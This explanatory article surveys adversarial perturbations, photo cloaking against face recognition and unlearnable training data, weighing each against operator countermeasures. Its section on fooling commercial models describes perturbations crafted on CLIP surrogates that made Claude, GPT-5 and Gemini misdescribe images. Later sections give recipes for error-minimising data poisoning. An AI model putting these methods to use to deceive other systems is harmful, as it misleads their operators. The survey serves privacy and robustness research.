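The perturbation sometimes transfers because models that learn the same task often rely on similar patterns. In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose the hidden classifier's weights are the same size as the surrogate's but match their signs at only 60 per cent of the pixels. Then 6,000 changes lower its score by 1.2 in total and the other 4,000 raise it by 0.8. The net drop of 0.4 is much less than 2 but still 20 times the typical effect of random changes. If the signs matched at only half the pixels, the perturbation would do no better than random changes.

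Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations could transfer between networks trained on separate sets of digits. The weakest effective perturbations barely transferred: a network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.9 per cent of the altered digits, against 2.4 per cent of digits with random noise of similar strength. When the researchers strengthened the same perturbations, the error rose to 43 per cent, while equally strong random noise kept it below 3 per cent. So a perturbation that only just fools the surrogate is probably too weak to fool other models.

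A protector can also calculate one perturbation against several surrogates at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. Another common technique is to resize or shift the image slightly between steps, so the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) combines both techniques for commercial models, because these differ more from the available surrogates and simple transfer works less well on them.

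### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separate models learn the same vulnerable patterns because many of these patterns are real clues to what an image shows, even though people don't perceive them. For example, a classifier can use a faint texture that usually accompanies cats just as well as it can use a pair of ears.

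They defined this for two categories, with the correct label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature $f$, a number calculated from the image, is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images. A feature is robust if it stays useful on average even after the worst permitted perturbation of each image. In the example with 10,000 pixels, suppose the score is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The score predicts the label perfectly, but a perturbation can move it by 2 and reverse its sign, so it is useful but not robust.

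The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photos in ten categories. The researchers altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a wrong category, then relabelled it with that category. A photo of a dog might now have the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photos and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, while random guessing would get about 10 per cent.

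In a stricter version, the wrong label always depended on the true one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. Anything the new network learned from the visible shape of a dog would lead it to mislabel real dogs. It still classified 43.7 per cent of unaltered photos correctly, which suggests that the perturbations contained information about real cats. The researchers also found that the network designs that learned best from such data were the most vulnerable to perturbations transferred from the original network.

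*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the main objection. Nakkiran calculated perturbations that pushed one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. These fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for perturbations made by ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own perturbations, the network trained on them classified only 2.5 per cent of the unaltered photos correctly. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network rather than patterns in the images.

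Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their account of transfer. Their reply seems right, and it matters to a protector because a perturbation that exploits one network's quirks is useless to her unless she has the operator's model.

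Other criticisms concern how much the experiment proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that in the version with random labels, faint traces of ordinary robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still learned to classify new images. He sees the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors.

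Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the hidden patterns are useful outside ordinary classification. They trained networks on images containing mainly these non-robust features and measured how well each network's internal representation worked for classification, compared with one learned from normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a network trained with labels kept about 65 per cent of its usual performance. One trained without labels, by matching different versions of the same image, kept only 7 per cent. Perturbations also hardly transferred between networks trained in such different ways, so a protector should choose a surrogate trained similarly to the operator's model.

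Researchers still do not agree on an explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks represent more features than they have dimensions for, so the features overlap and a small change can disturb several of them. This may be compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes experiments in which training for robustness made networks drop their non-robust features, leaving fewer features to represent.

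### Training the classifier on altered images

Adversarial training is the operator's most direct countermeasure. For every batch of training images, the operator runs projected gradient descent against the current network and then trains the network to give the correct labels for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

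The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the permitted set $S$ that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the network to make that error small. Training on random noise is not an adequate substitute. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noise of the same size still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel's colour values to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered photos and 45.8 per cent of photos altered by a 20-step attack with full access to the network. When they instead calculated the changes on an ordinary network of the same design, their own network got 86.0 per cent right. Someone using that ordinary network as a surrogate would therefore have lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

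Adversarial training with seven attack steps for each training step requires roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. It also requires a larger network. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way put every image in the same category. The training protects only against the kind of perturbation it used, and on handwritten digits the protection fell sharply once perturbations slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

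The adversarially trained network also does worse on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers, published up to 2024, with normally trained ones. The table shows averages for three groups of the adversarially trained classifiers. The last column compares each model with a normally trained one of the same or a similar design.

| Test images and limit per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
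|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison did much better, correctly classifying 93.6 per cent of unaltered photos and 75.3 per cent of photos under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research which found that robustness on CIFAR-10 rises with the size of the model and its training data, towards a ceiling of about 90 per cent. Part of the remaining error comes from altered images that fool people too.

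These scores are for an attacker who has the operator's model, so they overstate what a person with only a surrogate could do. But many operators may not use adversarial training. Bunzel argues that a loss of ten percentage points could make a model unusable in a real product, so perturbations might have to be a serious threat before a company accepts that loss.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

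Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and processes the image before the classifier receives it. Compression and blurring are simple forms of it. A more powerful form uses a diffusion model, a network trained to restore images corrupted by random noise. Image generators use such a model to turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps. For purification, the operator starts from the protected image and adds only a moderate amount of noise:

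$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;\tilde{x} + \sqrt{\beta}\;z.$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the protected image, $z$ is random noise, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise to add. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

Noise alone wouldn't be enough. In the example with 10,000 pixels, random noise with a typical size of 0.2 per pixel is 20 times as large as the perturbation, but it would move the score by only about 0.4, leaving most of the perturbation's shift of 2 in place. The noise helps because it hides fine detail, which the diffusion model then has to redraw from what it has learned about ordinary pictures. A faint pattern that doesn't belong in such pictures tends to disappear along with the noise.

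If the operator adds too little noise, the perturbation remains, but too much removes real detail, and the model fills in something plausible instead. That could be a serious problem if the task is to tell two sisters apart. Purification is also slow, because 50 steps mean running a large network 50 times for each photo, while the classifier runs once. But an operator building a face database has to purify each photo only once, and doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which protection someone used. The same approach can weaken the cloaks that artists add to their pictures.

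### Testing against an operator who adapts

A protection can look excellent in a test where the operator does nothing to counter it. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial examples made their original network fail 89.4 per cent of the time. A network that had undergone adversarial training failed on only 19.6 per cent of the same kind of examples, still calculated on the original network.

Many early defences stopped attacks that relied on the gradient by making it hard to calculate, but attackers then changed their methods. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), a later review of defences found that attackers with full access to the model had broken all of them except adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues used.

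With protective perturbations, the operator is the one who adapts. As with TrackMeNot, the operator can run a public protection program on photos, then use the pairs of original and altered photos to train a classifier that ignores the perturbation or a filter that removes it. A fair test therefore gives the program to someone playing the operator, lets that person retrain the classifier and purify the images, and counts the best result they achieve.

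Zhang and colleagues argue that protective perturbations will remain useful because a decade of new network designs hasn't removed the underlying weakness. The weakness may well last, but a future model could resist the pattern added to an old photo while remaining vulnerable to others.

### Fooling commercial models

Most recent tests of transfer involve multimodal models, which can answer questions about pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several versions of CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions, to calculate perturbations. One perturbation altered a computer-generated picture of a woman so that its embedding matched that of a man. Shown the original and the altered picture side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 said they showed two different people and cited their apparent genders. The perturbations still worked after common kinds of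 image degradation, though the method sometimes failed.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photo of a panda as a dog, and an altered photo of a pizza as a scene with elephants. These few chosen examples show that a single image can fool three companies' models, but not how often this happens.

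*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports how accurately five somewhat older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified images before and after alteration. On average, they classified 79.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Perturbations from the best earlier method, calculated on three ordinary image classifiers, lowered this to 56.8 per cent, and the paper's new method lowered it by more than 9 per cent again, to roughly half. The effect depends heavily on the method, as a 2018 method lowered the average only to 74.7 per cent.

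The results also depend heavily on the surrogate. In a multimodal model, a vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which a language model uses to write the answer. In tests on openly available models, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that perturbations transferred well between systems with related encoders, such as those based on CLIP, but much less between systems with unrelated encoders, even when the language model was the same. A protector who doesn't know which encoder a company uses can't easily predict whether her perturbation will work.

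Making a model uncertain comes closer to the aim of leaving its operator uninformed than making it confidently wrong. The method in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) is meant to do this by spreading the model's probabilities over many possible next words. In one test on commercial models, GPT-5.1 described an altered image as a football match, while Gemini 3.0 described it as resembling corrupted static or noise. The researchers did not limit the size of the change, so this test doesn't show that an unnoticeable one would have the same effect.

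A measured success rate may not last. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that its rates apply only to the models and settings tested, and that an update to a company's service can change the answers. Someone who tests an altered portrait on a chatbot today therefore learns little about how next year's version will describe it.

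## Can altered photos stop a system from learning a face?

A cloak is a change to a photo that is meant to make a face recognition system link a person's name to the wrong facial features, so that a later, unaltered photo of that person won't match. Two free programs, Fawkes and LowKey, let the public cloak photos, and researchers have since tested both against system operators who take countermeasures.

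### How a new photo finds a name

Researchers call the labelled photos the gallery and the new, unidentified photo the probe. The system finds the face in the probe, rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, and crops away the rest. The embedding that the feature extractor $f$ then produces often has 128 or 512 numbers. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, measure the distance between two faces as

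$$D(x_1,x_2)=\left\lVert \frac{f(x_1)}{\lVert f(x_1)\rVert}-\frac{f(x_2)}{\lVert f(x_2)\rVert}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Dividing each embedding by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. It is zero if they point the same way and two if they are at right angles.

Suppose a face recognition system represents each photo as a direction on a flat sheet of paper. A woman's ordinary photos all point to about 10 degrees, and a stranger's point to about 40. A street camera takes a picture of her that points to 12 degrees. Her own photos are the nearest, so the system reports her name. If her published photos had been altered to point to 120 degrees, the stranger's would be the nearest, about 28 degrees away. The system would then report the stranger's name, or no match if 28 degrees exceeded its limit.

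Some systems report only the nearest match. Others list the nearest 50 photos for a person to look through, as a police investigator might want. Protecting someone from the list is much harder, because their face must not appear anywhere on it.

### Fawkes moves a face towards somebody else

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described a program that shifts a person's photos towards another identity before publication. It picks some candidate identities at random from a public collection of faces and chooses the one whose embeddings are least like the user's. For each of the user's photos $x$, it takes a photo $x_T$ of the chosen person and searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that brings the two embeddings together:

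$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert f(x_T)-f(x+\delta)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DSSIM}(x,\,x+\delta)<0.007 .$$

DSSIM measures visible distortion by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and it is zero when they are identical. Using a different perturbation for each photo makes the cloaks harder to spot and remove. Aiming at a real face speeds up the search and avoids embeddings that the operator could recognise as outliers. The target face doesn't have to be in the operator's database.

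Shan and colleagues counted a cloak as successful when the operator's model identified an unaltered photo of the user as someone else. When the user and the operator used the same extractor, cloaks at the 0.007 limit succeeded every time. When the extractors differed, ordinary cloaks moved the embedding only slightly. To fix this, they computed the cloaks on an adversarially trained surrogate, which raised the success rate to at least 95 per cent for every pair of extractors they tried.

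A commercial test used 82 photos of one co-author, with 50 uploaded as the labelled set and 32 kept as unaltered probes. Ordinary cloaks worked on all the probes at Microsoft Azure, 34 per cent at Amazon Rekognition and none at the Chinese service Face++. Cloaks from the adversarially trained surrogate worked on every probe at all three services, but the test covered only one person's face.

Shan and colleagues also tested when the cloaks fail. With only two people in the database, success fell to 68 per cent, because there was often nobody else near the user's true position. Success fell below 39 per cent if more than 15 per cent of the user's photos in the database were uncloaked. It was 64 per cent against an operator whose extractor had much longer adversarial training than the user's surrogate, but a more visible cloak, with a DSSIM above 0.01, brought this back to 100 per cent.

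### LowKey moves a face away from itself

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that the Fawkes tests mostly assumed an operator who trains a classifier on each user's photos. Large systems usually take a ready-made extractor and look for the nearest embedding. LowKey therefore has no target person. It pushes the altered photo $x'$ as far as it can from the original $x$, in simplified form by solving

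$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lVert f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\rVert^2+\lVert f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\rVert^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x').$$

The sum runs over four surrogate extractors. $A$ finds, aligns and crops the face, so the program calculates a perturbation that should still work after the operator does the same. $G$ is a blur. Including a blurred copy favours smooth changes, which an operator can't remove by blurring the photo. LPIPS is another measure of visible change, based on a neural network's features, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

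The researchers protected 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, and submitted unaltered photos of them as probes. For the Amazon test, they added a million photos of other people to the gallery.

| Published photos | Amazon, nearest match | Amazon, nearest 50 | Microsoft, nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
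| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The figures are the shares of probes that the service identified correctly. Fawkes hardly affected the list of 50. Its perfect score in the earlier Amazon test came from one person and a very small gallery, so the larger test is a better guide to what most users could expect.

The LowKey paper reports much weaker protection for full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon's service had the right person among the nearest 50 matches for 32.5 per cent of probes, even at LowKey's strongest setting. Cherepanova and colleagues think this is because the service's hidden steps of finding, aligning and shrinking a face affect large images more. The figure fell to 11 per cent when each person had only five photos in the gallery, so publishing fewer pictures also helped.

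Both programs left visible marks. Fawkes could add something like a moustache or lines on the nose, and LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. With a slightly fainter version of LowKey, Amazon placed the right person among the nearest 50 for 17.2 per cent of probes, about seven times as often as with the standard version.

### An operator who trains on the cloaks

Neither of these tests gave the commercial services a chance to respond. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) looked at the problem from the operator's position. They used more than 50,000 FaceScrub photos of the 530 celebrities, with 70 per cent of each person's photos in the gallery and the rest as probes. In each trial, they cloaked all of one celebrity's gallery photos at the program's strongest setting and left the other 529 celebrities' photos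 unaltered. The system gave each unaltered probe the name of its nearest gallery photo. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the error rates.

With an ordinary extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified 55 to 77 per cent of the protected person's probes, depending on the program, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. In a separate comparison, the operator trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed extractor, as in some of the original Fawkes tests, and the error was at least 93 per cent. Cloaks therefore seem to work better against an operator who trains such a classifier than against one who searches for the nearest face.

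The first countermeasure needed only the public programs. The researchers cloaked photos of up to 265 of the celebrities and trained the extractor to recognise each person from both the original and cloaked versions. When they tested it on protected people outside this group, its error was no higher than for the average user, whichever program had cloaked their photos. The extractor also resisted the cloaks in a second collection, which covered 150 celebrities.

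This is easier than adversarial training, because the photos are already in the database and their cloaks don't change.

The operator can also detect cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on altered and unaltered photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It found 99.8 per cent of the photos altered by LowKey or by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8 per cent of the photos it flagged were altered. At Fawkes's weakest setting, it found 98.4 per cent. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos also found 99.8 per cent of LowKey's, but one trained on LowKey photos found 43.9 per cent of those from Fawkes.

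An operator can use such a detector to discard the cloaked photos and keep any others. In their tests, a single unaltered photo in the gallery was enough to break the protection. On the sheet of paper, one old picture at 8 degrees would be much closer to the street camera's picture at 12 degrees than anyone else's pictures would be.

They warn that the police might also single out people who use cloaks. The detector would be less reliable for this than the test suggests, because half the test photos were altered. If only one photo in 1,000 were cloaked, a detector with the same error rates would flag about two unaltered photos for every cloaked one. Those mistakes would hardly matter to a company cleaning its database, but they could matter a great deal to people wrongly flagged by the police.

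### An operator who waits

The second countermeasure required no knowledge of the cloaks. The researchers tried the same photos on other extractors, none of which had trained on cloaked photos. The table also includes the extractor that was trained on them.

| Operator's extractor | Fawkes, 2020 version | Fawkes, 2021 version | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | protects | protects | protects |
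| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | little effect | protects | protects |
| Celeb1M | little effect | protects (100% error) | protects |
| MagFace | little effect | little effect | protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | little effect | little effect | 16% error |
| WebFace, trained on cloaks | little effect | little effect | little effect |

The 2020 version of Fawkes worked only against WebFace, the model it used as a surrogate. The 2021 version also worked best against its own surrogate, Celeb1M, but it couldn't protect people who had already used the old version. When half of a person's gallery photos were cloaked with the old version and half with the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6 per cent.

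LowKey worked against every standard face extractor but failed against a version of the picture-and-caption model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. That system recognised about 92 per cent of unprotected faces and still recognised 84 per cent when LowKey was used, so LowKey roughly doubled its error rate.

An operator might hesitate to accept lower accuracy for everybody to defeat a few people's photo cloaks. The researchers avoided most of this loss by using MagFace, their most accurate extractor, first and the resistant one only when the nearest match was weak. They set the threshold for a weak match so that fewer than 2 per cent of unaltered photos needed the second extractor. The combined system was at least as accurate on unaltered photos as MagFace alone.

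### Why the order of moves matters

The wider claim of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is that no cloak of this kind can protect people for long, because the user has to move first. Suppose a user publishes a cloaked photo $\tilde{x}$ in year 0, and let $f_t$ be the extractor the operator has in year $t$. To stay protected until year $T$, the photo must fail to match with every one of

$$f_0,\; f_1,\; \dots,\; f_T .$$

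The operator needs only one extractor that works. If such an extractor had a one in five chance of appearing each year, the photo would have about an 11 per cent chance of staying protected for ten years, since $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$.

The researchers argue that cloaking photos is not an arms race, in which each new defence prompts a new attack, because the operator can keep using old photos. Once it can handle the cloaks of 2021, it can build its database from photos published up to then and ignore any with newer cloaks. A better cloaking program in 2022 protects new photos, but the old ones are enough to identify the user.

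The test shows less about how well cloaks work over time than the paper suggests. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes it defeated, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The 2020 version of Fawkes already failed on extractors that predated it. So the results mainly show that cloaks fail on models unlike their surrogates, whether or not those models are newer. This still helps a patient operator, who can try any of these models later.

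The researchers' experiment with ordinary photos gives better evidence of ageing. They calculated perturbations using four image classifiers from around 2015 and tested them on later ones. A classifier from December 2015 got 8 per cent of the altered photos right, and one from October 2020 got 57 per cent, against 83 per cent of unaltered photos. The improvement was uneven, since several models from 2019 did worse than the best one from 2018. Perturbations do seem to become less effective against newer classifiers, but a user could not predict how quickly.

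The argument also assumes that a face changes little over time. The researchers cite earlier work in which a system trained on pictures of people aged 20 could still recognise them at 30. Cloaks might protect a small child better, because the child's face will probably have changed a lot by the time a better extractor is available.

The operator must also have kept the photos. A company that stores only embeddings can't run an old picture through a new extractor, and would have to collect it again. By then the user might have deleted the photo or replaced it with one that has a newer cloak. A rule that made companies delete scraped photos would therefore weaken the operator's advantage even if it let them keep the embeddings, though outsiders can't easily check what a company has kept.

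Finally, the operator doesn't need to know which photos are cloaked or whether its new extractor has overcome the cloaks. It would probably adopt a better extractor anyway to serve its ordinary customers. The user has no way of learning that a cloak has stopped working.

### Keeping the cloak secret

An operator can train an extractor to ignore cloaks because every copy of the program makes them in much the same way. In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is for each user's program to use secret randomness when making cloaks. An extractor that had learned to ignore one person's cloaks might then fail to ignore another's. No program did this in 2021, and they described designing one as an open problem.

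Designing cloaks that an operator can't learn to defeat from samples may be hard, because two requirements conflict. A cloak has to work on an extractor the user has never seen, so it must rely on patterns that many models share. But cloaks must also differ so much between users that samples of some reveal little about the rest. Few patterns may meet both requirements. Even a successful design would stop only operators who train on samples, because those who wait for a better extractor don't need samples.

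### Decoy photos from other people

Cloaking new photos does little for someone whose unaltered pictures are already in the database. In FoggySight, a scheme by Evtimov and colleagues, volunteers alter photos of themselves so that the embeddings land near those of the person who wants protection, then publish them under their own names. If dozens of volunteers do this, the embeddings of her old photos stay where they are but are surrounded by those of the volunteers' photos, so a search for her face returns mostly other people's names.

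The test used 19 people and 50 unaltered photos of each. When all the volunteers aimed their decoys at the same photo of the person they were protecting, one of her own pictures was still the nearest match in 80 to 90 per cent of searches. When each volunteer picked one of her photos at random, this fell to about 20 per cent. Volunteers who had the operator's extractor needed two to four decoys for every unaltered photo.

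Without it, protection becomes much harder. To get Microsoft's service to identify the protected person in fewer than 10 per cent of searches, Evtimov and colleagues needed 36 decoys per unaltered photo and a limit on pixel changes about 12 times as high. Someone with 50 old photos online would need 1,800 decoys. Fawkes includes a smaller version of this idea, in which the user runs a second account with altered pictures of an invented or borrowed face. This kept protection above 87 per cent as long as fewer than 31 per cent of the user's photos in the database were unaltered, at least when the user knew the operator's extractor.

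The volunteers take a risk too. If one of them supplies most of the decoys, the system may report that volunteer's name whenever it sees the protected person, who might be a suspect or the target of a stalker. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want each volunteer to supply only a small share of the decoys.

The researchers recommend the scheme for creating doubt about who is in a photo, but say it is not enough for someone who must not be found. When volunteers picked their targets at random, searches that returned 100 photos always included the right person. The researchers consider this acceptable because so many other names appear too. But the protection seems weak against anyone who looks at the results, because the decoys still look like the volunteers. An investigator could compare the faces by eye and discard most of them.

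Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the operator can also match new pictures only against photos published before the first cloaking tools appeared, which excludes every decoy. This requires reliable dates and works only for people who already had pictures online by then, but a great many adults did.

### Retests in 2026

In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested LowKey and Fawkes again while developing a rival. They cloaked thousands of photos and checked whether three extractors still matched each one to its own original. ArcFace matched 97.4 per cent of LowKey's photos and 86.4 per cent of those from Fawkes at its strongest setting. VGGFace2 matched 97.0 per cent of LowKey's and 99.7 per cent of Fawkes's, and Facenet matched 47.0 and 51.9 per cent.

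These figures understate how well the programs would usually work, because a street camera never takes exactly the picture that someone has posted. On pairs of different photos of the same person, LowKey did better than Fawkes on all three extractors and about as well as the strongest new filters. All three extractors are based on designs from 2018 or earlier, so this retest is weak evidence of how the old cloaks would perform against a current commercial system.

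The new filters visibly change the photo. They imitate Instagram effects, such as a change of colour or a switch to black and white, and include the perturbation in the effect. When a black-and-white filter was trained on two of the extractors, they matched only 1.1 and 7.7 per cent of photos to their originals. Facenet, which was not used to train the filter, matched 9.6 per cent. The protection was weaker if the operator already had another photo of the person with the same filter, because the filter had changed both in a similar way. Using several different filters preserved more of the protection.

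Other recent methods disguise the perturbation as makeup or use an image generator to redraw parts of the face. Zhang and colleagues class these separately from faint noise. Published success rates for these methods often exceed 90 per cent, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found a fault in how researchers had measured them. They examined 13 methods and, for those published after 2021, could not confirm that any evaluation had aligned the face first. Most evaluations shrank the whole photo to the size the extractor accepts, or cropped it roughly.

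A real system crops more tightly, so in these tests the face reached the extractor about 1.28 times larger. The shrinking step then sampled the photo at different points, which could remove most of a finely detailed perturbation. For one extractor, moving those points by half a pixel of the shrunken image lowered a standard gradient method's success rate by 55.5 percentage points. With proper alignment, that method's average success rate fell from 54.8 to 24.4 per cent. The average for a method that concentrates smoother changes on the face fell only from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent.

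Parlayıcı and colleagues then calculated the perturbations through the alignment step, as LowKey had done in 2021. The standard method rose to 74.6 per cent and the smoother one to 98.2. On a commercial service and three modern recognisers that had not been surrogates, the correction added 24 to 58 percentage points. Fresh perturbations can evidently still work on current recognisers, and part of LowKey's lead over Fawkes probably came from this step, which later researchers dropped. These results cover only an operator's first attempt to process a photo, so they don't settle the argument about what happens when the operator tries again in five years.

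### Do cloaks lead people to publish more?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaks can leave people worse off than having no protection. Some cautious people who would never have posted a photo may post one because they trust the cloak. When the cloak fails, the operator can recognise people whose photos it would otherwise never have had.

The developers promoted their tools but also warned of their limits. Shan and colleagues reported complete success against three commercial services, but wrote that they did not believe Fawkes was future-proof. Cherepanova and colleagues presented LowKey as a way to avoid choosing between leaving social media and risking surveillance, but near the end of their paper they advised users to remain cautious about what they reveal. Someone who saw only the download page or a news story might easily have missed these warnings.

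The mechanism is plausible, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues give no evidence of how often it happens. To measure it, researchers would have to offer a cloak to only some people, then compare how many photos each group posts. Download counts are a poor substitute. According to Lagogiannis and colleagues, people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but few regularly use such tools on the photos they share, partly because of the visible marks.

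The harm also depends on what a person would have done without cloaking. Cloaking does little harm to someone who would have posted the photos anyway, and it may delay an operator's use of them by months or years. But if someone with no entry in the database posts a first portrait because it is cloaked, they now have an entry that may later identify them.

More attractive filters could increase both effects. In a survey of 630 people by Lagogiannis and colleagues, participants rated the black-and-white filter more acceptable than Fawkes or LowKey, even though it changed the photo most. But the version they rated was trained on ArcFace alone. VGGFace2 still matched 99.6 per cent of the photos altered by that version to their originals, and Facenet matched 87.4 per cent. Users could not tell this version from the stronger one by looks alone.

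## Can data be made useless for training?

A cloak is meant to spoil one person's entry in a face database, and the model behind the database works as well as before. Unlearnable examples, by contrast, are training data altered to make a model trained on them perform badly on unaltered data, although people can still see what each photo shows.

### Noise that leaves nothing to correct

A network learns by correcting its errors. Huang, Ma and colleagues had the idea of removing the errors in advance. In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), they describe noise that makes the network's answer to each training photo correct almost from the start, so training has little left to correct. They call this error-minimising noise. It solves two nested problems:

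$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the noise $\delta$ that gives each photo $x$ the smallest error $L$ for its label $y$, without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the network's values $\theta$ to reduce the error further. Adversarial training uses the same formula, except that the inner part maximizes the error.

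A program can't easily solve both parts at once, so it alternates between them. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos in ten categories, it repeats three steps:

1. Train a surrogate network on ten batches of photos with their current noise.
2. Go through all the photos and adjust each one's noise in 20 small steps that lower the surrogate's error. This is projected gradient descent with the direction reversed, and no pixel may end up more than 8 brightness steps (out of 255) from its original value.
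3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the altered photos, and stop once it is below 1 per cent.

Huang and colleagues deliberately train the surrogate in short bursts of ten batches. That is probably too few for it to learn what a ship or a frog looks like, so most of the reduction in error has to come from the noise.

They then trained new networks on the altered photos and tested them on ordinary ones. A network of the same design as the surrogate got 19.93 per cent right, compared with 94.77 per cent after training on unaltered photos. Random guessing would get 10 per cent. Three other designs got between 18.89 and 29.00 per cent, so the noise also worked well on designs it was not made with. Using one pattern for all the photos in a category lowered accuracy to 16.42 per cent. Calculating separate noise for each photo took about 60 per cent as long as training a network normally, and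 calculating the shared patterns took about 10 per cent as long.

### A pattern that works only in training

A simple example shows how invisible noise can outweigh a whole picture. Suppose a protector has photos of cats and dogs with 10,000 pixels each, and measures brightness from mid-grey, so that black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. She makes up a random pattern $p$ with a 1 or a −1 for each pixel. She then adds $0.01p$ to every cat photo and subtracts $0.01p$ from every dog photo, which nobody would notice. A network can check for the pattern by calculating

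$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} p_i\,x_i .$$

The pattern adds $10{,}000\times0.01=100$ to the score of every cat photo and subtracts 100 from the score of every dog photo. The picture has much less effect, because the pattern is random and most terms cancel. If a typical pixel differs from mid-grey by 0.2, the picture moves the score by only about 20 in either direction. The rule "a positive score means cat" is therefore right for almost every training photo.

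An ordinary photo doesn't contain the pattern, so its score is around 20 or −20 for reasons unrelated to the animal, and the rule is no better than a coin toss. The network could have learned about ears and muzzles instead, but that takes longer. Once the pattern has brought the training error close to zero, little error is left to push the network to learn them.

Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut, and networks also learn shortcuts from ordinary data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work in which networks failed to recognise cows without grass behind them.

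### Noise that increases the error

The error-maximising noise in ordinary adversarial examples can also spoil training. Huang and colleagues found that it didn't stop a network from learning when each photo had its own noise. But when Yu and colleagues trained a network on photos with a version of the noise developed by Liam Fowl and colleagues, its accuracy on ordinary photos was only 6.25 per cent. The difference probably comes from how the noise was made, since Fowl's version used 250 steps per photo and Huang's used 20.

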